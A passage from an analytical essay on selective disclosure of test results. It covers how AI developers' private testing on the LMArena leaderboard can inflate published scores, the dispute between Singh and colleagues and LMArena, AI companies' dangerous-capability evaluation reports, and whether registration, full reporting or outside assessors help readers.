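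If the figure of 50 points is right and scores follow a normal distribution, the 20 versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, only about 3 of the 50 points would then come from luck, and the other 47 would reflect a real difference in how well the versions please voters. LMArena is therefore right that a large gain has to come from a better model, at least as Arena's voters judge it. A developer that can test only one version is still at a disadvantage, because it cannot find out which of its candidates these voters would prefer.

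Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these margins are 95% intervals, identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. LMArena correctly replies that the intervals overlap and the gap is statistical noise, but the developer could still have published only the higher score. Choosing the better of two identical copies would raise the published score by about 6 points on average.

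They then submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which they had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. That gap is harder to attribute to luck, and a developer who saw both scores would have known which version to release. One pair of versions cannot show how large such differences usually are.

Even a model with a real lead on the leaderboard may not be better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of data from Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival on a set of difficult Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so it cannot show how much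 a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that a model can get better at answering Arena's prompts without knowing more.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said that the Llama 4 model it had listed was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator added the publicly available version to the site so that voters could judge it separately.

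#### What readers could have known

Singh and colleagues call private testing an "unstated policy". LMArena replies that it published its rules in March 2024. The surviving policy text from LMSYS (2024), the name the operators then published under, supports part of this reply. Under the policy, the site would test unreleased models anonymously, share the results privately with their developers and let developers withdraw a model during testing. A careful reader could therefore have known that some scores would never become public.

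A reader could not have known how many versions Meta tested. LMArena's reply says that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers can test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy did not. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones, but a reader needs the number for Meta to interpret Meta's score. Without it, she is like the investors in Jiang's example, who see a hedge fund's record but do not know when trading began.

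The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of 2025. Even if access was equal, published scores would have meant different things for developers who tested different numbers of versions.

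LMArena has since changed its rules. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar mark to any model that was on the site anonymously before its release, as does the version dated 30 April 2026 (Arena, 2026). The policy now explicitly allows developers to test multiple versions. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model that is not yet generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

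New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, because the developer did not choose the model based on those votes. The developer still keeps the advantage of having found the version that Arena's voters like best. The current policy still lets developers see results for unreleased models privately and withdraw those models, and it does not require anyone to publish the withheld scores or say how many there were. Singh and colleagues had asked for both disclosures, along with a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

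### Developers' own evaluation reports

AI companies also test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and publish reports on the results. The company runs the tests, chooses what to disclose, and often decides which result would count as alarming.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often report strong scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and conclude that the model is safe, without explaining why those scores imply safety. If so, publishing more scores would not be enough. Readers also need to know which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. If the company would have declared the model safe whatever the score, a reader learns nothing from the declaration, though she may still learn from the score.

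### Registration, full reporting and outside assessors

Registration means recording a test publicly before anyone knows its result. It can be very useful to a Bayesian even if the discloser still hides bad results. In the earlier example of a seller who reports every pass and no fails, one reported pass left the buyer with a credence of 0.56, because she did not know whether there had been a second test. She could find this out from a register, and would then know as much as if he had published everything.

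A naive buyer would not benefit from the register. If it listed two tests and the seller reported one pass, she would ignore the second entry, and her credence would stay at 2/3 when it should be 0.4. The laboratory evidence suggests many readers would also ignore the missing result. Full reporting would help them more because it would show them the failed test.

A law that requires disclosers to publish a certain number of results does little if they can choose which ones. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, senders with 10 or 50 balls already showed nearly as many as they could, so requiring them to show the maximum would have changed almost nothing.

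The researchers also simulated such a law for senders who drew one ball and could show one. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' beliefs stayed at 0.32 if receivers interpreted each ball as before, and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted it correctly on average. The gain was small partly because deception-averse senders, whose silence had been informative, now had to show a good ball even if they drew it from a yellow urn.

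In their theory, requiring the discloser to publish more results always helped the receiver. Naming those results in advance, as a register of planned outcomes does, prevents the discloser from choosing the best ones, but it can also leave the receiver with less information. A perfect Bayesian learned more from the best three of ten balls than from three unselected ones. The receivers in the experiment gained almost nothing from this extra information, so a regulator concerned about ordinary readers would lose little by giving it up.

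An outside assessor can make individual results more trustworthy without preventing selection. Arena, for example, ran the contests and the public cast the votes, but developers could still see the scores before choosing which versions to release. The FDA assessed all 74 antidepressant trials, yet doctors who relied on journals saw a selected set. If the maker of the device hires a laboratory and can withhold its report, the buyer faces the same problem as when the maker runs the test. An assessor changes this only if it can publish whatever it finds and say how many versions it tested.
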